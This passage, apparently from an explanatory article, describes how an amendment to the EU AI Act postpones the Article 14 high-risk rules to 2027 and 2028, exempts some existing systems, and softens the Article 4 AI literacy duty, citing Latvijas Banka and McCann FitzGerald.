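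Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before the 2027 date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030.

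The amended Article 4 sets a weaker duty, which applies whether or not a security agent is high-risk. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
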